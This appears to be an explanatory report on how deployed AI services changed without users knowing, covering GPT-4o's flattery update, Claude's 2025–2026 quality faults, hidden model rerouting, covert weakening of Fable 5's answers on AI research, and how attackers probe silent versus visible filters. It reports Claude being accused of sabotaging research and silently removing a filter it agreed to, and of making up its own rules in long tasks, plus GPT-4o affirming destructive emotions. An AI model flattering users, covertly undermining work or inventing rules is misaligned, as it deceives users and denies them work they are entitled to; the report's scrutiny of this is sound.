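| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The service gained 11 right answers and lost 6, for a net improvement of 5. Judging only by the total scores before and after, it could have lost anywhere from 0 to 15. If all six new errors concern blood thinners, the service is now worse for a clinic that mostly treats heart patients.

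Real updates follow this pattern. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 2,000 medical questions, its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points. But 7.7% of its answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong, so about 4.4% became right and 3.3% wrong.

An update can make a service worse for one customer and better for others. *Zeno* (2023), based on interviews with people who build machine-learning products, describes a team that relied on Google's speech-to-text service to detect filler words such as "um". After an update, the service stopped transcribing them. Many customers probably preferred the cleaner text, but this team had to switch to Amazon.

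### Describing an update by its results

If users can learn little about an update's effects from its ingredients, a company could describe the effects instead. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed a report that lists the kinds of input that a model now handles better or worse. They run the old and new versions on examples with known answers, and software groups similar examples on which the versions differ. A person then names each group and checks a few examples to see whether the name fits. Users can search the list for the groups that matter to them.

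Eyuboglu's team tried this on six commercial updates. A new version of GPT-3 answered questions better on average, improving on 21.2% of the examples but getting worse on 14%. In three image-tagging services, the team found 63 cases in which an update had made a service significantly worse on a recognisable group of pictures. Google's service had improved slightly overall between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy in tagging people in black-and-white photos had fallen by 17.7 points, and its accuracy on stop signs by more than 60 points. The drop on black-and-white photos would have mattered to a newspaper that used the service to search its photo archive. In the release note for its own image service, Microsoft mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

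Outsiders can compile a changelist without any information about the training if they have answers from both versions, but it will be incomplete. The groups that Eyuboglu's team found accounted for only 5% to 17% of the variation in how the image updates affected different pictures. The method also depends on an answer key. Such a key can record whether a photo contains a stop sign, but there is none for how much an assistant should praise a user's business plan. A changelist for GPT-4o in April 2025 would have missed the flattery unless someone had first decided to measure it.

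### What better tests and staged release can catch

If a company can measure an update's effects before most users are exposed to it, it doesn't have to predict them from documents. The April update would probably have failed even a simple sycophancy test, since OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release. Such a test might not need to cover every subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trained five smaller open-weight models to be sycophantic about legal questions, and they became about equally sycophantic about finance, security and sport. This pattern was regular enough to predict one model's behaviour fairly accurately from measurements of the others.

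Developers who can see a model's internal activity have further options. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could help predict which questions a model would answer badly afterwards. The toxic persona pattern sometimes appeared before ordinary testing revealed any misalignment. Companies can also limit side effects during training. Usama and Qadir penalized changes to answers outside the intended subject. The penalty cut such changes to between a third and a seventh of their level without it, though one of the two main models lost part of its small medical improvement. Such methods could support the plans in which some regulators approve specified changes in advance.

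All of this works best for problems someone has anticipated. In open-ended chat, it is hard even to tell what an update has changed, because a model's responses can vary without one. In Usama and Qadir's tests, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses.

Releasing an update in stages can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but small trials miss rare ones. If an update seriously misleads one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case, while a trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance. At that rate, such an update would have seriously misled 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025.

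The company also has to recognise the problem when it occurs. OpenAI first tested the April update on a small group of users, and the flattery was easy to see, but the users liked it. The volunteer trials OpenAI later promised might work better, because they are meant for people who want to give direct feedback, and a volunteer can explain that an answer was pleasant but wrong.

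## Claude's quality faults of 2025 and 2026

Unlike GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude got worse without any retraining, in August 2025 and again in March 2026, because of problems in the software around its weights. Both times, users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes and published a detailed account.

### Three faults in the serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells access to it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments to the serving software, but Anthropic aims for equally good answers on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025, describes three faults that lowered their quality:

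| Fault | Models | Start | Anthropic's fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4, with the rollout continuing until at least September 16 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 (the Opus models had recovered by August 28) |
| Errors in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 (the account gives both) | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

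The misrouting began when Anthropic was preparing to let Sonnet 4 process a million tokens at once. Some ordinary requests went to the servers configured for these long inputs, and the answers were worse, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. At first, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

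About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect many users, because each user sends many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 44 messages has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, if each message is routed independently. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests also depended on where customers had bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

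The corrupted output came from a setting meant to make the Google chips run faster. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault could exclude the most probable token. Before the serving software draws a token, it narrows the choice to the most probable ones. Anthropic's models are spread over many chips, which makes sorting the probabilities slow, so the company used a faster approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. Parts of the computation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

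In August 2025 Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate method, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Suppose Claude has written "These two medicines should" and gives "not" a 95% probability of being the next word and "be" 3%. If the bug drops "not", the software will probably choose "be" and reverse the advice.

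This bug was hard to reproduce because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

### Why Anthropic was slow to notice

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It did not open an investigation until late August.

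Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks and gives the change to a small group of users. These precautions failed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it writes a line of code with a syntax error, runs the program and corrects the line, a test of only the finished program will record a success. The user still pays for the extra steps, and in a chat about medicines there may be no error message to prompt a correction.

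Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict when its engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers had few examples to work from. When complaints jumped on August 29, they did not immediately suspect that day's change in how requests were distributed, because it was a standard adjustment.

The public learned about the faults piece by piece. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quoted an early notice in which Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours. He thought the admission was notable because complaints about worsening models often turn out to be unfounded. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two other bugs, including the misrouting, as resolved. By the company's own later account, this was premature, because the misrouting fix did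 not reach all of its own servers until September 16 and was still rolling out to Amazon's service the next day.

### Less reasoning by default

The faults of 2026 were in Claude Code itself, a program that developers run on their own computers. It sends the model a task, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as reading a file or running a test, and sends back the results until the task is done. Each action is called a tool call. Claude Code also supplies a system prompt, sets the reasoning effort and selects which parts of the earlier conversation the model receives. Programmers call such a program a harness.

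On April 23, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building similar products. Anthropic says the API was unaffected.

In the first change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. When the company released Opus 4.6 in February, the default was high, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks.

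Anthropic disclosed this change, unlike OpenAI when it later altered the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. A dialog in Claude Code explained the reasons, and the changelog described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Some people missed both. One developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they found out only after output quality "nosedived", and that repairing the damage took perhaps a day. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

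Anthropic says in its April account that it reversed the change on April 7. According to its changelog, that day's release restored high effort only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code with an API key or through another company's cloud. Anthropic's digest for April 20–24 lists the same correction for individual Pro and Max subscribers who used Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. The release notes place this second correction in version 2.1.117, one version after the release that supposedly completed the repairs.

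The changelog also shows that customers who paid through an API key but worked in Claude Code had received medium effort too. The statement that the API was unaffected can therefore be true only for customers who sent requests from other software.

### A bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts on a task. Claude Code normally sends this reasoning back with each later request, so the model has a record of why it made its earlier choices. Claude Code also relies on the servers' cache of recently processed text, which expires after a long pause. The next request then has to process the whole conversation again, which is slow and uses up much of a subscriber's allowance.

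On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove the older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it kept removing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

Here is how that could affect a short session, assuming one block of reasoning per turn:

1. A developer asks Claude Code to repair a shop's software, which sometimes charges customers twice. The model reasons that the software resends a payment when the bank is slow to reply. It gives every payment a number so that the bank can ignore repeats (block 1). The developer goes to lunch for 90 minutes.
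2. The developer returns and asks for the same repair to refunds. Claude Code keeps only the latest block of reasoning, as intended. The model discovers that the refund system accepts only short numbers, and uses a different format there (block 2).
3. The developer asks for a test. Claude Code should now send both blocks, but it sends only block 2. The model writes a test for slow replies (block 3).
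4. The developer asks for a tidier version of the code. Claude Code sends only block 3. The model receives code with two number formats but not the reasoning behind them, so it may make them the same and break the refunds.

| Request after lunch | Reasoning the model should receive | Reasoning it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair refunds | Block 1 | Block 1 |
| Write a test | Blocks 1 and 2 | Block 2 |
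| Tidy the code | Blocks 1, 2 and 3 | Block 3 |

The conversation and the edited files were still there, so the model could work out the reason again. But it could also repeat or undo work, and users did report forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The problem was worse if the developer sent a message during a tool call, because Claude Code treated the message as a new turn and dropped the reasoning for the work in progress.

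The constant deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, because the text in each request no longer matched what the servers had stored. Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers reached their usage limits unusually fast. The change was meant to save subscribers time and allowance, but it probably used more of both. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

### The 25-word limit

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. The model tended to write at length, so the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm.

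During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each with a wider range of tests. On one test, it linked the instruction to a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on April 20. Such a drop is plausible, since GPT-4 also got worse at counting happy numbers when it stopped writing out its steps, and Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness helps it with hard problems. But Anthropic doesn't name the test, give its size or explain whether 3% means percentage points. It also says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

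A drop this small is easy to miss. Suppose a coding tool completes 80% of tasks and a company tests it twice, on 500 new tasks each time. The two results will differ by 3 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time, even if nobody has changed the tool.

### Why the decline looked random

Each change reached different people at different times. The table shows what three imaginary developers would have experienced, based on the dates in Anthropic's account and release notes. All three use Opus 4.6 throughout.

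| Developer | March 10 | March 30 | April 12 | April 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team plan, default effort, often resumes old sessions | Less reasoning | Less reasoning, forgetful | Normal | Length limit |
| Max plan, default effort, always starts new sessions | Less reasoning | Less reasoning | Less reasoning | Less reasoning, length limit |
| Has chosen high effort, always starts new sessions | Normal | Normal | Normal | Length limit |

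If these developers compared their experiences on March 30, one would describe a forgetful tool, one a slightly careless tool and one a tool that worked perfectly. On April 12, the Team subscriber would think the trouble was over and the Max subscriber would disagree. Their combined complaints would look like a vague general decline with no obvious starting date, and ordinary randomness in the model's answers would make the pattern even harder to see.

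### How the bug got past Anthropic's checks

Anthropic reduced Claude's effort after weighing speed against quality, and its tests had shown the loss in quality in advance. The deletion bug, however, went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff.

The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and automated tests would not normally wait that long. Many employees were also using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tested public versions. Anthropic searched for more than a week before it found and confirmed the cause.

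Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026) writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 of them open at the time, and estimates that he wrote more prompts in such sessions than in new ones. He is only one user, and a heavy one, but Anthropic had reason to know that people worked this way. On the day it shipped the bug, it also added a message to Claude Code for users who came back after 75 minutes or more, suggesting that they clear the old conversation.

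Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the company already knew which change to examine. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes, and engineers who receive many false alarms may ignore a real one.

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks of its live systems. Those checks may have helped it rule out the serving software quickly in 2026, though it doesn't say so. They could not be expected to catch a harness that sent the model incomplete information, because the servers would still process each request correctly. In April 2026, the company promised to have more staff use the public version, to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt,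 and to release changes gradually if they might reduce the model's intelligence.

### What users contributed

Anthropic says its users made the repairs possible, especially those who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Complaints that Claude had become stupid were of little use. On Hacker News in early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team asked a dissatisfied user for the ID of a feedback report, to find out whether there was a fault or the result was "within variance". Another user replied with the IDs of five reports.

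InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. This shift fits the causes Anthropic later identified, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit.

Logs are better evidence that behaviour has changed than of why it changed. According to the analysis discussed on Hacker News, Claude's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. A user who claimed to be the analysis's author accused Anthropic of reducing Claude's reasoning when its servers were busy and hiding the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, and might have skewed the analysis because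 the stored logs no longer contained it. He also pointed to a February change that let Opus 4.6 adjust how long it thought, and to the medium default effort setting. He did not mention the deletion bug, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed. Users who had already raised the effort setting and still saw problems therefore had good reason to find his explanation incomplete.

Other outside figures are harder to use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. The measure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 3%. Nolan also cites tests by the firm Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Such small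 differences between separate models provide almost no evidence of whether Claude Code got worse in March.

### What the published accounts establish

Anthropic had little to gain from inventing these faults, and the amount of technical detail makes its admissions credible. Outsiders can check some of that detail. The company reduced one of the problems behind the token-choice fault to a short piece of code, and showed the compiler's engineers how to reproduce the other. The release notes confirm the change in effort. Since April 16, developers have also been able to record the full requests that Claude Code sends, which would show whether earlier reasoning was missing.

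A user who read every line of the changelog would have learned about only one of the three changes. The entries for March 26 and April 10 list dozens of fixes, some as small as a crash caused by a number in a settings file, but not the deletion of reasoning or the repair. The entries for April 16 leave out the length instruction. Anthropic has since announced some changes of this kind. For example, Anthropic (2026) noted on November 4, 2026, that Claude's earlier thinking "can now be dropped" when users resume certain old conversations.

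Much of the rest depends on Anthropic's word. Only Anthropic can count the misrouted requests of 2025, and it published no such figures for the other two faults of that year or for the Claude Code sessions that lost their reasoning. Outsiders also can't confirm that the list of causes is complete. According to InfoQ, Reddit users complained that Claude Code passed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which showed up only in detailed logs. Anthropic didn't discuss this in its account. Another user reported that instructions to be brief remained after April 20. The phrases this user quoted differed from the word limits Anthropic had withdrawn, so the user and Anthropic may both be right.

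Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, and this claim about motive is the hardest to check. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that its API had recently been available only 98.95% of the time. This shows that computing power was scarce, but not that Anthropic made the changes for that reason. Less reasoning saves the company money and also shortens users' waits, so either motive could explain the change.

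Anthropic wrote in April, "We never intentionally degrade our models," but it had knowingly chosen a default setting for Claude Code that performed slightly worse in its own tests. Developers who kept the default got the weaker results. Anthropic's statement is consistent with this choice if "models" means the weights and excludes the settings that Claude Code applies to them.

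## Changes companies chose and did not announce

In four episodes between September 2025 and July 2026, a company deliberately gave some users a different model, a weakened model or less reasoning without telling them at the time. These episodes exclude Anthropic's misrouting of requests and deletion of Claude's reasoning, which were unintentional, and its March 2026 cut to Claude Code's reasoning effort, which it told users about. OpenAI and Anthropic had described some of these measures in public documents, but a user who has read that a service sometimes switches models still doesn't know whether it did so for a particular answer.

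### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that a model they hadn't chosen was answering some of their messages. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was testing a router that sent messages on "sensitive or emotional topics" to a stricter model, such as GPT-5 or a variant that users identified as gpt-5-chat-safety. The router handled each message separately, so someone who asked about a recipe, then mentioned a dying parent, then went back to the recipe could get the middle answer from a different model.

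ChatGPT showed no notice of the change. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said users could find out by asking the model. Few people would think to ask, and they would have to ask again after every message.

One user documented the switch, and others got similar results. A technical review by a user called Lex found that harmless personal messages often triggered it, as did questions about the model's own awareness. Another hidden model seemed to handle requests that might involve something illegal.

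OpenAI had announced part of this in a blog post that month, which described emotion-based routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Turley's description was much broader, covering any conversation that touched on sensitive or emotional matters. A reader of the blog post would have expected a switch during a crisis, but not after a remark about a bad day at work.

OpenAI had a serious reason to be careful. The GPT-4o update it withdrew in April had affirmed some users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and people attached to the chatbot seemed especially vulnerable. Critics found the switching patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. OpenAI has kept the automatic switching for safety.

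### Suspected hacking in Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI pointed out that defenders and attackers use the same techniques, so refusing all such requests would have blocked legitimate security work.

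On the afternoon of February 12, 2026, a paying user noticed that Codex had become much slower and had a "very different feeling". In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on Hacker News, the user described turning on the program's detailed logs and finding that the response named the model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. This is good evidence, because the name came from OpenAI's own servers. But a user who hadn't noticed the slowdown would have had no reason to look. OpenAI had added a rerouting message only to a test version of Codex's command-line program, and said the other versions would get one within days.

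The checks also flagged people they weren't meant to catch. OpenAI acknowledged that they might reroute legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It let affected users regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access. The Hacker News user had done this but reported that the rerouting came back.

OpenAI applied the checks to whole accounts, so a programmer flagged for testing a company's network could also get the older model when working on an ordinary web page. It planned to judge most requests individually later. It said it expected to reroute a "very small portion" of traffic but gave no number, and it asked users to report mistakes. Until the notices arrived, most users who were rerouted by mistake had no way of knowing.

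### Weakened answers from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but more safeguards. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the Claude app passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The app did the same with suspected distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

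Anthropic treated requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train the largest models, differently. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original system card's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic said it could alter the prompt, attach a small set of extra weights, or add a pattern to the network's internal activity, as OpenAI's researchers had done with the "toxic persona". Fable 5 would still be writing the answer, so a label naming the model would have been accurate without revealing the change.

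Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening around 30% or more of their requests. AI developers probably send more than the average customer, which would lower that share.

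Unlike the changes at OpenAI, this one became public because the company described it on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Otherwise it might have stayed hidden, since outsiders would have had to notice that a small number of answers were slightly worse than they could have been. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's launch announcement listed only the visible safeguards and promised that users would be told about every switch. A customer who read only the announcement would have thought Anthropic always disclosed its interventions.

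Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 could speed up the work of other AI developers whose models pose similar risks and may have weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that a technical barrier would also stop customers who ignored the terms.

Researchers began to protest within hours. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the secrecy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI raised an objection that disclosure alone could not resolve: Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while holding others back.

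Late on June 10, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and began passing requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8 with a notice, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction altogether would be much better. A June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company rewrote the description of the safeguard. Anthropic did not identify the answers it had already weakened, so a researcher who had used Fable 5 on launch day couldn't know which results to recheck.

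Anthropic warned that people could get around the visible version more easily, so the classifier would have to flag more harmless requests for a while. Its other classifiers were already flagging harmless requests. On June 10, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus. A commenter on the LessWrong post was switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and said the work was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% by August.

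Notices also help independent testers know what they have measured. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable's safeguards redirected to it, and the combined pass rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that Opus handled roughly 15% of the tasks. If Anthropic had hidden the switches, the testers would have seen only the 22.0% and attributed it to Fable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, or 55.56% when testers counted blocked questions as failures. The higher score is closer to what the model can do, while the lower one is closer to what a biologist would have got from the service that month.

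### GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning budget

In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI had cut the reasoning budget of GPT-5.6 Sol from 960 to 128. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had run temporary experiments with the setting. This confirms that OpenAI varied it without announcing the change, but the two numbers come from the users, and the acknowledgement doesn't show how many people got less reasoning or how much worse their answers were.

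A fall from 960 to 128 would be an 87% cut, but answers would not necessarily be 87% shorter or worse. If the number is an upper limit, the model might answer an easy question without reaching either value, but it might do much worse on a long programming task with the lower limit. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, because a single score would not show how much reasoning the model used. If OpenAI lowers a customer's reasoning budget, the customer gets the performance at a different point on that curve, under the same model name.

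This matters for anyone who chooses a model by its published scores. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 29, 2026) advertised that Sol "with max reasoning" beat Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding ability at less than half the cost. The comparison is a good guide only for customers who get as much reasoning as the testers did.

A company running an experiment can have a good reason not to tell users which version they have, because those who know their version does less reasoning may judge the same answers more harshly. But the company can announce that an experiment is under way without saying who is in which group, and publish the dates and settings afterwards. A developer whose code got worse in July could then check whether an experiment was running at the time. Some customers, such as a hospital running its own tests, would also need a way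 to opt out.

### What users are told now

Both companies have since adopted more open policies for flagged requests. The table compares their current policies, as described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* and an OpenAI help page.

| Service | What happens to a flagged request | What the user sees | What the user can choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude apps with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 | A less capable Claude model answers, or Anthropic blocks the request | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered | Turn switching off, so that the conversation pauses instead |
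| Anthropic's API | Anthropic blocks the request | A response marked as a refusal | Set up another model to take over |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI runs an extra check before showing the rest of the answer | A message about the check, and another if the answer fails it | Retry with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna |

Anthropic lets users turn off switching, so someone who would rather have no answer than a weaker one can rephrase the question or pick another model. In June, Anthropic's system card described some Claude interfaces in which users could not change this setting.

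The notices also matter because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. If a patient asks an everyday question about two medicines, a toxicology paper in the web search results could trigger a classifier. After a switch, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, and without a notice the patient would not know to do that.

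OpenAI makes a narrower promise, that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", meaning the button for retrying with a faster model. A user has to press the button to change models, so the promise rules out little that was likely to happen. It doesn't cover ChatGPT's automatic model switches for safety or changes to the reasoning budget. After an account sends many risky requests about hacking or biology, OpenAI may also temporarily apply extra checks to everything that account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including questions on other subjects.

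### When secrecy helps security

Anthropic defended its original choice by saying that it could release a hidden safeguard sooner and aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives. A visible safeguard takes longer, it said, because people can probe it and the company has to make it robust before release.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains why a filter is harder to probe when it acts silently. Automated attacks on a filter try many versions of a request and use each result to choose the next one. If the system gives notice when the filter flags a request, the attacker learns immediately which versions were caught. If the only sign is a slightly worse answer, the attacker has to assess the quality of every answer to find out.

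Telling a user that another model answered reveals one fact about one request, whereas publishing what a classifier looks for helps every attacker at once. An honest user can do little with that fact except decide whether to trust the answer, but someone who sends thousands of requests can combine such facts. In principle, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no results are enough to single out one possibility among a million.

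A label therefore reduces security only slightly when attackers can already tell that a request failed, either from an outright refusal or from a hacking program that doesn't run. Ordinary users can sometimes tell too, like the programmer who noticed that Codex had slowed down. In such cases, omitting the label mostly misleads people who trust the service and don't check.

Anthropic's own practice is evidence that labeling is practical. From the first day, it told users when it switched models over hacking and biology, where it feared the gravest harm. The LessWrong post raises the question of why Anthropic didn't hide those safeguards if hiding works better. Anthropic's explanation suggests that a robust classifier can still work when users know about it, and that the one for AI development wasn't ready. If so, secrecy made up for an unfinished classifier, and the case for secrecy weakens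 as the classifier improves.

The argument for secrecy is strongest when only a notice would clearly reveal the change. This was true of Fable 5's hidden safeguard, since it is hard to tell whether advice on training a large model is the best the model could give. One commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that Chinese developers would detect the safeguard within a few hours. Another replied that this may not be easy for someone who has never seen the unweakened model. The reply is convincing for a newly released model, since almost nobody outside the company has an unweakened copy for comparison.

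Even then, a company could delay the notice instead of giving none. It could tell customers at the end of each month how many of their answers it had weakened, which would be of little use to an automated attack that needs a result after every attempt. It can also make attempts expensive. Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this only for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where its false positives are rarest. Anthropic still charges honest users for some requests it blocks by mistake, but they know about the blocks and can complain.

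Complaints help make a filter accurate. As the LessWrong post argues, users can't report false positives they never see, and a company that gets no complaints has little incentive to fix the errors. A hidden filter could also grow to cover more subjects without anyone outside the company noticing. Only Anthropic could check its claim that its hidden safeguard would have very few false positives.

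The security argument has little to do with the other two kinds of change. No one is trying to evade a filter when OpenAI tests a smaller reasoning budget. When emotional messages trigger a switch to another model, the person who might evade the filter is usually the one it is meant to protect. A notice could teach someone in distress to reword messages until the warmer model comes back, which is a reason to word it carefully. But users found out about the switching anyway, and a label can name the model without revealing which words triggered the switch.

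A label that names the model also isn't enough. It would have revealed the switches in ChatGPT and Codex, but it would have stayed the same when Anthropic weakened Fable 5 and when OpenAI changed Sol's reasoning. To cover these cases, companies have to tell users when they have limited an answer, whichever model wrote it.

### Accusations of sabotage in November

The hidden safeguard continued to cause suspicion after Anthropic dropped it. In late November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models "try to sabotage" machine-learning research at every stage, according to *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026). Many Reddit users reported the same experience. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, complained that Claude had agreed to filter people by race, then removed the filter without saying so.

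Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He said that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and follows them too rigidly. He added that people were sharing screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card.

Arbus may well be right, since models make plenty of mistakes even when nobody has deliberately limited them. But users can't tell a hidden limit from an ordinary mistake, and in June Anthropic had announced a measure that relied on this. Its denials are now harder to believe, and users have no labels or logs to check them against.

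Arbus also told Schirano that Anthropic does not "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. One is writing kernels, the low-level routines that run on AI chips, where he put the model at about the level of Opus 5.5. Such a limit is part of the weights and applies to every customer, so nothing changes during use that could trigger a notice. Customers can learn of the limit only if Anthropic tells them about it.

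## Testing from outside whether a model has been changed or swapped

The programmer who caught OpenAI switching models in Codex had a log that named the model. When a provider supplies no label, or a wrong one, customers can examine only the answers. Since 2024, researchers have developed statistical tests that do this. Some check whether a service has changed since an earlier date, and others check whether a hosting company serves the model it advertises.

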